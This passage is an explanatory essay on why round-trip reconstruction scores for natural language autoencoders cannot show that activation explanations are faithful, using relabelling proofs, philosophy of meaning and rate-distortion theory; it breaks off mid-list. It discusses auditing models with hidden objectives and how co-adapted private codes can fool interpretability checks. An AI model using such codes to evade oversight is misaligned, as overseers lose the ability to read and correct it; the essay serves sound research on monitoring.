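# Why round-trip reconstruction cannot by itself show that an explanation is faithful

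## What does a round-trip test measure, and what is a faithful explanation?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output. A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token position, called an activation, which is typically thousands of numbers long. The activation holds what the model has computed at that point and passes on to later layers, but its numbers have no obvious meaning to a person reading them.

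Some tools that turn activations into readable explanations include a round-trip test, in which a second component turns the explanation back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original, the better the explanation scores. Nobody has an answer key for what activations mean, but this test only needs the original activation, which is always available. A close match shows that the explanation carries information about the activation, but not that the explanation is true.

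An example from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break. Their system turned that activation into five snippets of English. The snippets describe a comic verse about an animal, probably a rabbit, with "rabbit" as the likely punchline, and Opus 4.6 did end the couplet with "a starving rabbit". But the snippets also quote a header, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence about wearing a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

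### From an activation to a text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input through a bottleneck. An encoder compresses the input into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The code is too small to hold a copy of the input, so the network has to find a concise description (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is a short English text.

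Fraser-Taliente and colleagues freeze a target model, the language model whose activations they want to explain, and make two other models from copies of it. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written explanation. It receives a fixed prompt requesting a description of a vector, in which the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the word vector at one placeholder. It then writes four or five snippets, under 500 tokens in all. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only this text, placed inside another fixed prompt. It consists of a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a fixed vector) that turns the copy's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

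A verbalizer that starts as an exact copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received a mid-network activation as input. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. The researchers cut off texts at random points, recorded the target model's activation at the last token before the cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text up to that point. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

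Claude saw no activations during this step. Its instructions were to name the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words, and to focus on what that model must be "thinking about". So the first explanations an NLA learns to write are informed guesses about a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this introduces unknown biases into the bottleneck.

Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward, takes over from there. The training loop runs as follows:

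1. Draw a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write a group of explanations for each.
2. Adjust the reconstructor by one step of ordinary regression, so that its guesses move closer to the true activations.
3. Adjust the verbalizer so that explanations with a higher reward become more likely. The reward is the negative squared error of the reconstruction, $r(h,z) = -\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $AR(z)$ the reconstructor's guess.

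Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, though they do not consider this strictly necessary. More importantly, they add a penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(AV_\phi \parallel AV_{\phi_{\mathrm{init}}})$, that grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start ($D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another). The penalty keeps the prose fluent. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began to produce garbled text while their reconstruction score went up.

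*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes nearly the same design, which Slava Chalnev developed independently. Chalnev worked with the middle layer of a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, and first trained the verbalizer to answer questions with known answers and to guess nearby tokens. The reward was the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors. The design also included a fluency penalty, measured against the original model.

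### What the score measures

The quantity that training minimizes is the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

A raw distance means little without a yardstick, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

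Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a baseline that ignores the text and always predicts that average. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and the baseline gives 0. If the activations have a variance of 1.0 and the reconstructions have a mean squared error of 0.3, the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.70. With a variance of 0.5, the same error would give an FVE of only 0.40, which is one reason not to rank NLAs for different target models by FVE.

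The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on sixteen H100 processors raised the figure from 0.38 to 0.71. The released verbalizer *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, which outside researchers have since audited, reaches 0.752 according to its model card. Some studies use cosine similarity instead. For unit vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the two measures rank reconstructions in the same order.

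FVE compares activation vectors with their reconstructions, averaged over many activations, and doesn't score individual sentences of an explanation. It also depends on the particular reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, because a text scores well if that reconstructor can recover the activation from it. As Chalnev puts it, the incentive is to "say something that makes the model land in a similar state". In the extreme case, the verbalizer could copy out the original prompt. The reconstructor, being a copy of the same model, would then produce almost exactly the right activation, and the reader would learn nothing beyond the prompt. The length limit rules out full copying in the Claude NLAs, whose training contexts are longer than 500 tokens, but their explanations do sometimes quote the context word for word.

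Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn by reconstruction, but they rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the encoder computes the code $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$, a long list of strengths, one for each direction. Training keeps most strengths at zero, and the decoder adds up the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, each weighted by its strength. A person or a language model later labels each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, so the label is never part of the round trip. The strengths can also be wrong even when the sum is right, and wrong codes give wrong attributions "regardless of reconstruction fidelity", according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026).

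### True of what?

Whether an explanation is true depends on what it is supposed to be true of. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input conversation, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the model's whole computation. The couplet provides a claim of each kind.

| Level | What the claim is about | Example claim |
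|---|---|---|
| Transcript-level | The input text | The line mentions a carrot |
| Activation-level | What the activation holds | The activation at the line break holds "rabbit" as a likely coming word |
| Processing-level | What the model computes with it | The model uses that word to choose how the second line will end |

Anyone can check the claim about the carrot by reading the prompt. The activation-level claim is harder to check, since "rabbit" appears nowhere in the text before the line break. Under Denamganaï's strict definition, an activation settles a claim only if the claim holds for every run of the model that could have produced exactly that activation. So a true statement about the transcript can fail at the activation level, because the activation may no longer contain the detail. The processing-level claim can fail even if the activation-level one holds. Carrots are associated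 with rabbits, so the activation might contain a trace of "rabbit" that later layers don't use.

The verbalizer's own abilities make the levels easy to confuse. It is a full language model, so if it recovers enough of the context, it can continue the reasoning itself. Given an activation from the middle of "4 * 7 =", it might recover the problem, do the multiplication and write "28". The answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether the target model had computed 28 at that point.

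Chalnev ran this kind of test and found roughly the opposite. For sums with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer, and they contained its first digit 52% of the time. A linear probe on the same layer and position decoded that digit correctly every time.

A probe is a small, separately fitted model, usually linear, that tests whether a given property can be read from an activation. Researchers fit it on examples with known labels, and it can use every dimension of the activation at once, whereas an SAE learns its directions without labels. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, a probe predicted one quantity well (0.925 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), although no single SAE direction passed the study's tests for it. Probes give evidence only at the activation level, because a successful one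 shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A probe also tests only for the property someone thought to fit it to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count this in favour of NLAs, whose explanations once suggested that Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as a native Russian speaker, which hardly anyone would have built a probe to detect.

### Faithful, plausible, useful, readable

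Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reasons. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

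An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misstate what the model relied on.

An NLA explanation can have these properties in any mixture. It is readable because of the warm start and the fluency penalty, and it tends to be plausible because it is usually on topic. There is also evidence that it can be useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, describes a test in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. With an NLA and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15%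 of the time, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is better evidence than Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights would provide, because the researchers knew the motivation and the auditor had to name it. The result shows that the explanations contain some true and important information, but it doesn't show which sentences contain it.

Specialists use "faithful" in different senses, so it is safest to name the level each time. Jacovi and Goldberg use it at the processing level, as do Šekrst and Geld, who call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applies the word to individual claims that are true of the activation and that the reconstruction depends on, and expressly excludes the model's later computation. An explanation could therefore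 meet Dingeto's standard and fail the processing-level one. The meaning of "plausible" also varies. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an experimental study of the warm start, uses it to mean roughly what transcript-level truth means here, and avoids "true" because it has no ground truth for the underlying computation.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that we cannot directly observe a model's reasoning, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness was unattainable and asked for graded measures instead of a yes or no. FVE measures how well a vector can be recovered from the text. Because it is graded, automatic and takes little compute, someone might mistake it for the measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

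### What the inventors claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to what the activation contains. They warn that the verbalizer can confabulate (write fluent claims with no support in the source) and add its own inferences. They also say that nobody can trace a given phrase back to a part of the activation. They think explanations would probably degenerate into text that only the reconstructor can use if training pressure were strong enough, though they have not seen this in their main runs.

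They base their claim that explanations improve with training on separate tests, five prediction tasks in which a grader works from the explanations. Scores rose on all five, sometimes modestly (from 83% to 86% on one task for Opus 4.6). They advise users to read for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and check findings by independent methods, as they did in their own case studies.

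Anthropic's announcement says the method turns "Claude's thoughts into text" and calls an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". The second phrase accurately describes the training reward, which the announcement says is used because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check the explanation directly. But the phrase also treats recovering the activation as a substitute for the explanation being true. Šekrst and Geld call the paper careful and the announcement not. That is a little harsh, since the announcement also tells readers that explanations can be wrong and repeats the advice about themes and corroboration.

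Their other objection is stronger. Researchers can corroborate an explanation of ordinary behaviour by inspecting the training data or intervening on the model. They may have no way to corroborate an explanation of a hidden objective in a production model, and such cases are a large part of why people want the tool.

In those cases the reconstruction score may be the only number a user has. Denamganaï has proved that one can exchange the meanings of the words wholesale without changing that score, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that scores nearly as well as an ordinary one although almost all its claims about the text are false. A high score therefore does not show that everything in an explanation is true. If a reconstructor recovers an activation closely from an explanation, which of the explanation's claims does this give us reason to believe, and are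 they claims about the transcript, the activation or the model's processing?

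## Why does changing what the words mean leave the score unchanged?

Suppose a target model has only four possible activations, all equally likely, one each for texts about dogs, cats, bread and taxes. The verbalizer writes one of four sentences ("The text is about dogs", and so on), and the reconstructor turns each sentence back into the original activation exactly. Every sentence is true, and the FVE is 1.

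Now exchange the sentences, and let the reconstructor adjust to the exchange:

| The text was about | Sentence before | Sentence after | Activation the adjusted reconstructor returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | "about dogs" | "about cats" | Dogs |
| Cats | "about cats" | "about bread" | Cats |
| Bread | "about bread" | "about taxes" | Bread |
| Taxes | "about taxes" | "about dogs" | Taxes |

Reconstruction is still perfect, because each activation still has its own sentence and the reconstructor maps that sentence back to the activation. But none of the sentences is true any more. Both systems have the maximum FVE, so raising the pass mark would not distinguish them.

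There are 24 ways to assign the four sentences. All 24 give an FVE of 1, though only one makes every sentence true and nine make none true. If n messages are assigned sentences at random, each sentence has a 1/n chance of being in its proper place, so on average n × 1/n = 1 sentence is true, whatever the value of n. The average fraction of explanations that are true is therefore a quarter with four messages and one in a million with a million messages.

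Real explanations can stay true after a relabelling, because one sentence can be true of many activations. "The text is about an animal" would still be true if dogs and cats were swapped, and "The model is processing text", Denamganaï's example of an empty account, would still be true after any exchange. But a relabelling makes the specific content wrong, and that content is the reason for reading an explanation.

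### The general proof

Denamganaï proves the same result for any NLA. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling, meaning a one-to-one map from the set of texts the verbalizer can write onto itself. Apply $\sigma$ to everything the verbalizer ($AV$) writes, and have the reconstructor ($AR$) apply the inverse, $\sigma^{-1}$, before it reads. Where the original verbalizer would have written a text $z$, the new one writes $\sigma(z)$, and the new reconstructor returns

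$$AR\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = AR(z).$$

The two changes cancel, so each activation leads to the same reconstruction as before. If the verbalizer samples its text at random, the distribution of reconstructions stays the same. Any score that depends only on the composed map $AR \circ AV$ (where $\circ$ means "applied after") is therefore identical for every relabelling of a given NLA (Denamganaï, Proposition 3.8). This includes FVE, cosine similarity, and any other comparison of activations with their reconstructions.

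The proof requires only that the score depend on the reconstruction and not directly on the explanation's wording. If someone edits the explanation before passing it to the reconstructor, the changes to the verbalizer and reconstructor may no longer cancel, so the proposition doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to the fluency penalty in NLA training, which depends directly on the verbalizer's words.

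Proposition 3.9 is about the person reading the explanation. Let $M$ be a reader who is given an explanation and several candidate accounts of the activation, and let $J_M$ measure how well $M$ ranks the true account above the false ones. Then

$$J_M(\sigma \circ AV) = J_{M \circ \sigma}(AV),$$

where $M \circ \sigma$ is a reader who interprets each text $z$ the way $M$ interprets $\sigma(z)$. Rewriting all the explanations has the same effect on $M$ as leaving them alone and giving $M$ a different dictionary. The proof takes one line, because by the definition of $M \circ \sigma$ both readers give every candidate the same score. How much $M$ learns therefore depends on whether $M$'s dictionary agrees with the one the verbalizer and reconstructor share, and $M$ takes no part in the round trip.

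Denamganaï gives two examples. If $\sigma$ swaps each true claim with a particular false one, a reader who takes the words at face value will choose the false account. If $\sigma$ is random, the explanation becomes text unrelated to the activation, and the reader does no better than with an explanation of something else. Neither change affects the reconstruction score, so no threshold on that score, however high, can guarantee that a reader can tell a true account from a false one.

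### A report that is always wrong

A relabelling can swap only the explanations that differ in a single claim and leave everything else in plain English. This is more worrying in practice than scrambling the whole text, because the rest of the explanation would still prove correct when checked.

Suppose an explanation makes a claim about a feature with two equally likely values, such as whether the writer of a text is sincere or sarcastic. Suppose also that the feature, $s = +1$ or $s = -1$, shifts the activation by $\sqrt{v}\,s$ along one direction, independently of everything else in the explanation, so it contributes $v$ to the variance of the activations. The claim is a report $t$, also $+1$ or $-1$, which is correct with probability $p$ whichever value the feature has.

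Under squared error, the best guess is the average value given the report:

$$\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{v}\,s \mid t] = \sqrt{v}\,\big(p\,t - (1-p)\,t\big) = \sqrt{v}\,(2p-1)\,t.$$

Without any report, the best guess would be 0, with an average error of $v$. With the report, since the average of $s \cdot t$ is $2p-1$, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\sqrt{v}\,s - \sqrt{v}\,(2p-1)\,t)^2\big] = v\,\big[1 - (2p-1)^2\big].$$

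The report has reduced the error by $v(2p-1)^2$.

| How often the report is correct ($p$) | Error removed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $v$ |
| 90% | $0.64v$ |
| 80% | $0.36v$ |
| 50% | $0$ |
| 10% | $0.64v$ |
| 0% | $v$ |

A report that is always false scores as high as one that is always true, because the reconstructor can learn to reverse it. For the same reason, a report that is wrong nine times in ten scores higher than one that is right eight times in ten. Only a report that is as likely to be wrong as right is useless to the reconstructor.

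If we could measure this one report's contribution and found it to be $0.64v$, we would know that $p$ was either 0.9 or 0.1, but not which. With ten independent features of this sort, 1,024 combinations of upright and inverted reports have the same total score, and only one of those combinations has all ten reports upright.

Checking that the reconstructor uses the claim doesn't show that the claim is true. If someone flips the report in the finished text without retraining anything, the error rises to $v[1 + 3(2p-1)^2]$, which is $4v$ whether the report was always true or always false. By this check, the false claim is as well grounded as a claim can be. Dingeto calls such wording a co-adapted private code when the reconstruction depends on it only because of a convention between the two models trained together.

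### Lanterns in a belfry

The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of arrangement in 1969, when he asked how signals come to mean anything. In an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, a sexton sees whether the British soldiers are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere goes home or rides out with the appropriate warning. There are six ways to match the three signals to the three situations, and all six work equally well if the sexton and Revere use the same one. Lewis called a convention an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked as well, and it perpetuates itself because neither party gains by changing it alone.

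Denamganaï treats NLA training as a game of this kind. The verbalizer corresponds to the sexton and the reconstructor to Revere, and the score measures how close Revere comes to the right response. The human reader is a bystander who can also see the lanterns. The bystander may feel sure what two lanterns mean, but the arrangement works just as well if the bystander is wrong.

On Lewis's account of ordinary language, a population uses a language when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, meaning that speakers try to say only what is true in that language and listeners believe them. People naturally trust an NLA's explanations because they are written in English, but the reconstruction reward doesn't require the explanations to be true in English. It rewards correct reconstruction in whatever language the two models share, and English is one of many that would work.

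Hilary Putnam's permutation argument resembles the relabelling proof even more closely. It shows that we can change what a language's words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Suppose some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, and let "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" to trees. "A cat is on a mat" is still true, and with suitable assignments for other possible worlds, it is true in exactly the same worlds as before. Putnam directed the argument at metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is the way it is regardless of how we describe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, realists must then accept either that a theory that passes every conceivable test could still be false or that words like "cat" have no determinate reference, and both options look absurd.

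In both arguments, a test of how well the whole system fits does not settle what its parts mean. But Putnam's exchange keeps every sentence true, and it casts doubt on whether words have settled referents at all. Denamganaï's exchange keeps the score but makes the sentences false, which is only possible if English words already mean something definite to the reader. The relabelling proof therefore depends on the definite meanings that Putnam's argument calls into question, so one can accept the proof without being a sceptic about meaning.

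Putnam held that any proposed constraint on reference would be just more theory, whose words one could reinterpret along with all the others. Lewis (1984) replied in *Putnam's Paradox* that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not merely make our description of the constraint true. The same distinction applies to NLAs. Adding "these words have their ordinary English meanings" to every explanation would not fix their meanings, because a relabelled verbalizer could produce the same sentence. A reconstructor that cannot undo the relabelling is a constraint of the kind Lewis had in mind.

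### Could truth still go with a good score?

The propositions compare different relabellings of the same NLA. Denamganaï notes that, among the NLAs that training actually produces, the reconstruction score could still correlate with what readers can learn. The propositions therefore do not show that the score has no bearing on truth.

Every relabelling of an NLA would produce the observed score with the same probability, so the score is not evidence for one relabelling over another. A high score is informative to someone who already has good reason to think that the two models use ordinary English, but it gives them no more or less reason to think so. In the two-valued example, a reader who knows that $p$ is above one half can conclude from a gain of $0.64v$ that the report is right nine times in ten.

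In trained systems, better reconstruction seems to go with more information about the source, but not reliably with a larger share of true claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes retrained NLAs whose explanations became better at distinguishing their own source from similar ones as reconstruction improved. The measure of separation rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information) to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training updates, yet confabulations covered between 41.5% and 68.3% of the tokens in the resulting explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the context stayed roughly flat during training. In the ordinary NLA that *How robust are natural language autoencoders* uses as its control, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement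 learning, while the FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

### A reconstructor that already reads English

The best reply to the relabelling argument is that real reconstructors cannot undo every exchange of meanings. An NLA's reconstructor starts as part of a language model that reads ordinary English, and its prompt introduces the explanation as a text to summarize. The warm start then trains it on descriptions that are mostly meant to be true. If only the verbalizer changed and began to write "cats" for dogs, the reconstructor would return the activation for cats, and the reward would fall sharply.

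If the reconstructor is fixed and reads the sentences as ordinary English, false reports lower the score. Suppose the activations in the four-sentence example are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so their variance is 3/4. A wrong vector is at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so exchanging the sentences until every one is wrong lowers the FVE from 1 to 1 − 2/(3/4), or about −1.67. For the two-valued feature, a fixed reconstructor that treats the report as true always guesses $\sqrt{v}\,t$. The report then reduces the error by $v(4p-3)$, which is $v$ if the report is always true and $-3v$ if it is always false.

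This reply is compatible with the algebra. The objection is to the premise that training can reach the adjusted reconstructor, $AR \circ \sigma^{-1}$, as easily as the original. Given how people build NLAs, the adjusted one is certainly harder to reach, which is reason enough to dismiss most wholesale scrambles.

 

The warm start and the fluency penalty keep the explanations in English, which the reconstruction reward does not do by itself. Consistent with this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw garbled text in runs without a warm start.

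The reconstructor in an NLA starts out reading English, but it doesn't stay fixed because training keeps adjusting the two models to each other. For a two-valued feature, training can settle into a stable state where the report is always true or one where it is always false. The true report is the more likely result if the reconstructor initially favors the English reading, but chance may determine the result if it has no initial bias.

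*How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that the English reading is also fairly easy to override. Its NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the control, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. Denamganaï points out that this NLA is not a relabelling of the control, but its reconstructor started as a copy of the same English-reading model and still learned to use false statements.

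The fluency penalty can also fail to favour true reports over false ones. Suppose the verbalizer makes the true report with probability $q$ after the warm start, and further training leads it to make the same report every time. The Kullback–Leibler penalty is then $-\ln q$ if it always makes the true report and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it always makes the false one. With $q = 0.9$, the penalty is 0.11 nats for the true report and 2.30 for the false one, which strongly favours the true report. With $q = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.69 nats for either report.

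The penalty therefore favours the ordinary meaning of a claim only where the warm start already made the verbalizer better than chance at getting that claim right. Claude wrote the warm-start descriptions from the text alone, so the verbalizer should be better than chance on many claims about the transcript, such as what a passage is about. This is much less likely for a claim about the target model's processing that nobody could infer from the text, such as whether the model is concealing an aim.

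## What does rate-distortion theory say a good score proves?

A high reconstruction score proves that an explanation's text carries information about the activation, but it doesn't establish what the words mean. The reconstructor receives only the text, so it cannot recover the activation unless the text depends on the activation. For any given score, rate-distortion theory gives the minimum amount of information about the activation that the text must carry.

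### Information without meaning

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes the problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Messages usually mean something, but Shannon considered their meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer needs to know how many messages the sender could have chosen. Choosing one of $N$ equally likely messages conveys $\log_2 N$ bits, so one of the four sentences about dogs, cats, bread and taxes conveys 2 bits, whether or not it is true.

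Mutual information extends this idea to messages that are only partly reliable. It measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. For an activation $H$ and an explanation $Z$, it is

$$I(H;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,z)}{p(h)\,p(z)}\right],$$

which is zero if the text is unrelated to the activation. Consider again the report on whether a writer is sincere or sarcastic, which is correct with probability $p$. It carries $1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits about the feature. That is 1 bit if the report is always right or always wrong, 0.53 bits if it is right or wrong nine times in ten, and nothing if it is right half the time.

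The formula contains only probabilities, so a relabelling doesn't change the result. Mutual information also includes dependence unrelated to an explanation's claims. If a verbalizer writes "big" for some activations and "large" for others, its choice of word carries information about the activation, although a reader would read both words the same way.

### The guarantee

Rate-distortion theory is about imperfect copies. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, asked how much information a sender must supply if the receiver can tolerate a certain average error, or distortion. The answer is a function $R(D)$, the smallest amount of information with which any system can keep the average distortion at or below $D$:

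$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat h\mid h)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(H,\hat H)]\,\le\, D} I(H;\hat H).$$

Here $\hat H$ is the reconstruction and $d$ is the distance measure the engineer chose. As Shannon stressed, $R(D)$ depends on both the source and this measure.

To apply this to an NLA, we need to get from the reconstruction back to the text. The reconstruction depends on the activation only through the text, and processing a message cannot add information about where it came from. This is the data-processing inequality. It follows from writing the information that the text and the reconstruction jointly carry about the activation in two ways:

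$$I(H;Z) + I(H;\hat H \mid Z) = I(H;\hat H) + I(H;Z\mid \hat H).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the text learns nothing more about the activation from the reconstruction. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore

$$I(H;Z) \;\ge\; I(H;\hat H) \;\ge\; R(D).$$

If an NLA reconstructs activations with an average distortion of $D$, its explanations carry at least $R(D)$ bits about those activations on average. This bound, like the score, applies to whole explanations, not single sentences.

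The verbalizer reads only the activation, so by the data-processing inequality its explanation cannot carry more information about any fact than the activation does. Denamganaï adds that the activation cannot carry more information about transcript-level truths than the transcript does. An ideal reader who already has the transcript would therefore learn nothing about those truths from the explanation.

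An experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) seems to contradict this. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify essay writers' native language, bloggers' age group and the period in which a book was written. They worded each question in 32 ways and gave the model either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight activations taken from it. With almost every wording, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the explanations.

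The result is compatible with the inequality, which limits how much information an explanation contains, not how easily a reader can use it. Denamganaï notes that a fact could be easier to use in an explanation than in the activation it came from. The essays contain all the evidence about the writers' native languages, but Qwen3-8B apparently couldn't report what it had picked up from that evidence until an NLA put it into words.

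The transcript sets no such limit on processing-level truths for a reader who doesn't know the model's weights, because activations also reflect the weights, including any disposition the model acquired during fine-tuning. But a single activation may not hold everything the model's later computation depends on, because later layers also use activations at earlier token positions. So an explanation could report everything in one activation and still omit the reason for the model's answer.

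### How many bits is an FVE of 0.75?

The value of $R(D)$ depends on how the activations are distributed, which nobody knows exactly. A Gaussian (bell-curve) source is a useful idealization because it has a simple formula. For one Gaussian dimension with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error,

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FVE}}.$$

An FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so it requires $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit per dimension.

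Each activation of Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers. If these were independent Gaussians with equal variances, an FVE of 0.75 would require 3,584 bits. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports an FVE of about 0.75 for its retrained NLA on this model, and it capped explanations at 150 tokens in its evaluations. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most 17.2 bits, and 150 tokens at most about 2,580. If explanations this short can reach that score, the activations must take fewer bits to describe than independent Gaussians with equal variances would.

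Even 2,580 bits is far more than readable English could carry, because that figure counts every possible string of tokens, including gibberish. Shannon made a similar point about telegraphy, where messages can be coded more briefly because some letters, such as E, are much more common than others, such as Q. If each token of an explanation were on average as hard to guess as one of 16 equally likely options, each token would carry 4 bits, and a 150-token explanation would carry 600.

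Suppose instead that 100 directions hold 90% of the variance, divided equally, and the other 3,484 directions share the remaining 10%. The cheapest code for Gaussian directions with variances $\sigma_i^2$ costs

$$R = \sum_i \max\left(0,\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda}\right)$$

bits, where $\lambda$ is a common error level chosen to give the required total. Directions with a variance below $\lambda$ get no bits at all. To reach an FVE of 0.75, the code can leave 25% of the variance unexplained. Ignoring the 3,484 small directions uses up 10 percentage points, which leaves 15 for the 100 large ones. Their variance is 0.90/0.15 = 6 times their permitted error, so the cost is $100 \times \tfrac12\log_2 6$, or about 129 bits.

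| FVE | Bits needed if 3,584 directions vary equally | Bits needed if 100 directions hold 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2,369 | 79 |
| 0.75 | 3,584 | 129 |
| 0.80 | 4,161 | 158 |

At 4 bits per token, about 32 tokens could carry the 129 bits, and the rest of the explanation could be unrelated to the activation. The explanation would contain nothing about 97% of the directions, so a high score can come from a few dominant ones.

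Real activations are not Gaussian, which weakens the guarantee further. Among sources with the same variances, a Gaussian source needs the most bits for a given squared error, so the figures in the table are upper limits on what the score guarantees. In the extreme case of the four perpendicular activations for dogs, cats, bread and taxes, two bits are enough for an FVE of 1, whereas a Gaussian source would need infinitely many. Converting an FVE into a guaranteed number of bits requires knowing how the activations are distributed.

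### What the distance measure allows a text to omit

FVE weights each feature by its share of the variance, which need not match its importance to the model. For example, a model might answer "yes" when the activation is positive along one direction and "no" when it is negative, even though that direction holds only 1% of the variance. A reconstruction that sets this direction to its average and gets everything else exactly right has an FVE of 0.99, but it doesn't show which answer the model will give. A reconstruction that gets this direction right and sets everything else to its average has an FVE of 0.01, but it is enough to determine the answer.

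In the example with 100 large directions, the error level $\lambda$ at an FVE of 0.75 is 0.15% of the total variance. The code that reaches this score with the fewest bits would therefore give some bits to a feature with 1% of the variance, but none to an independent feature with 0.1%, however much the model relied on it. A trained verbalizer is not an ideal code, so it might omit the larger feature too. That would lower the FVE from 0.75 to about 0.74, which someone looking only at the score would hardly notice.

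Bazzani and Mossing found signs of such omissions in trained NLAs. They followed four versions of the method on Qwen3-8B, with three runs of each, through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, two of them fell while the reconstruction reward kept improving:

- **Historical period.** The task was to place prose written between 1700 and 1920 in one of three periods.
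- **Mathematics.** Qwen3-8B had to answer competition problems immediately, without writing out any working. A language model then judged whether the explanation of the last activation before the answer mentioned a technique that might have produced it, such as Vieta's formula.

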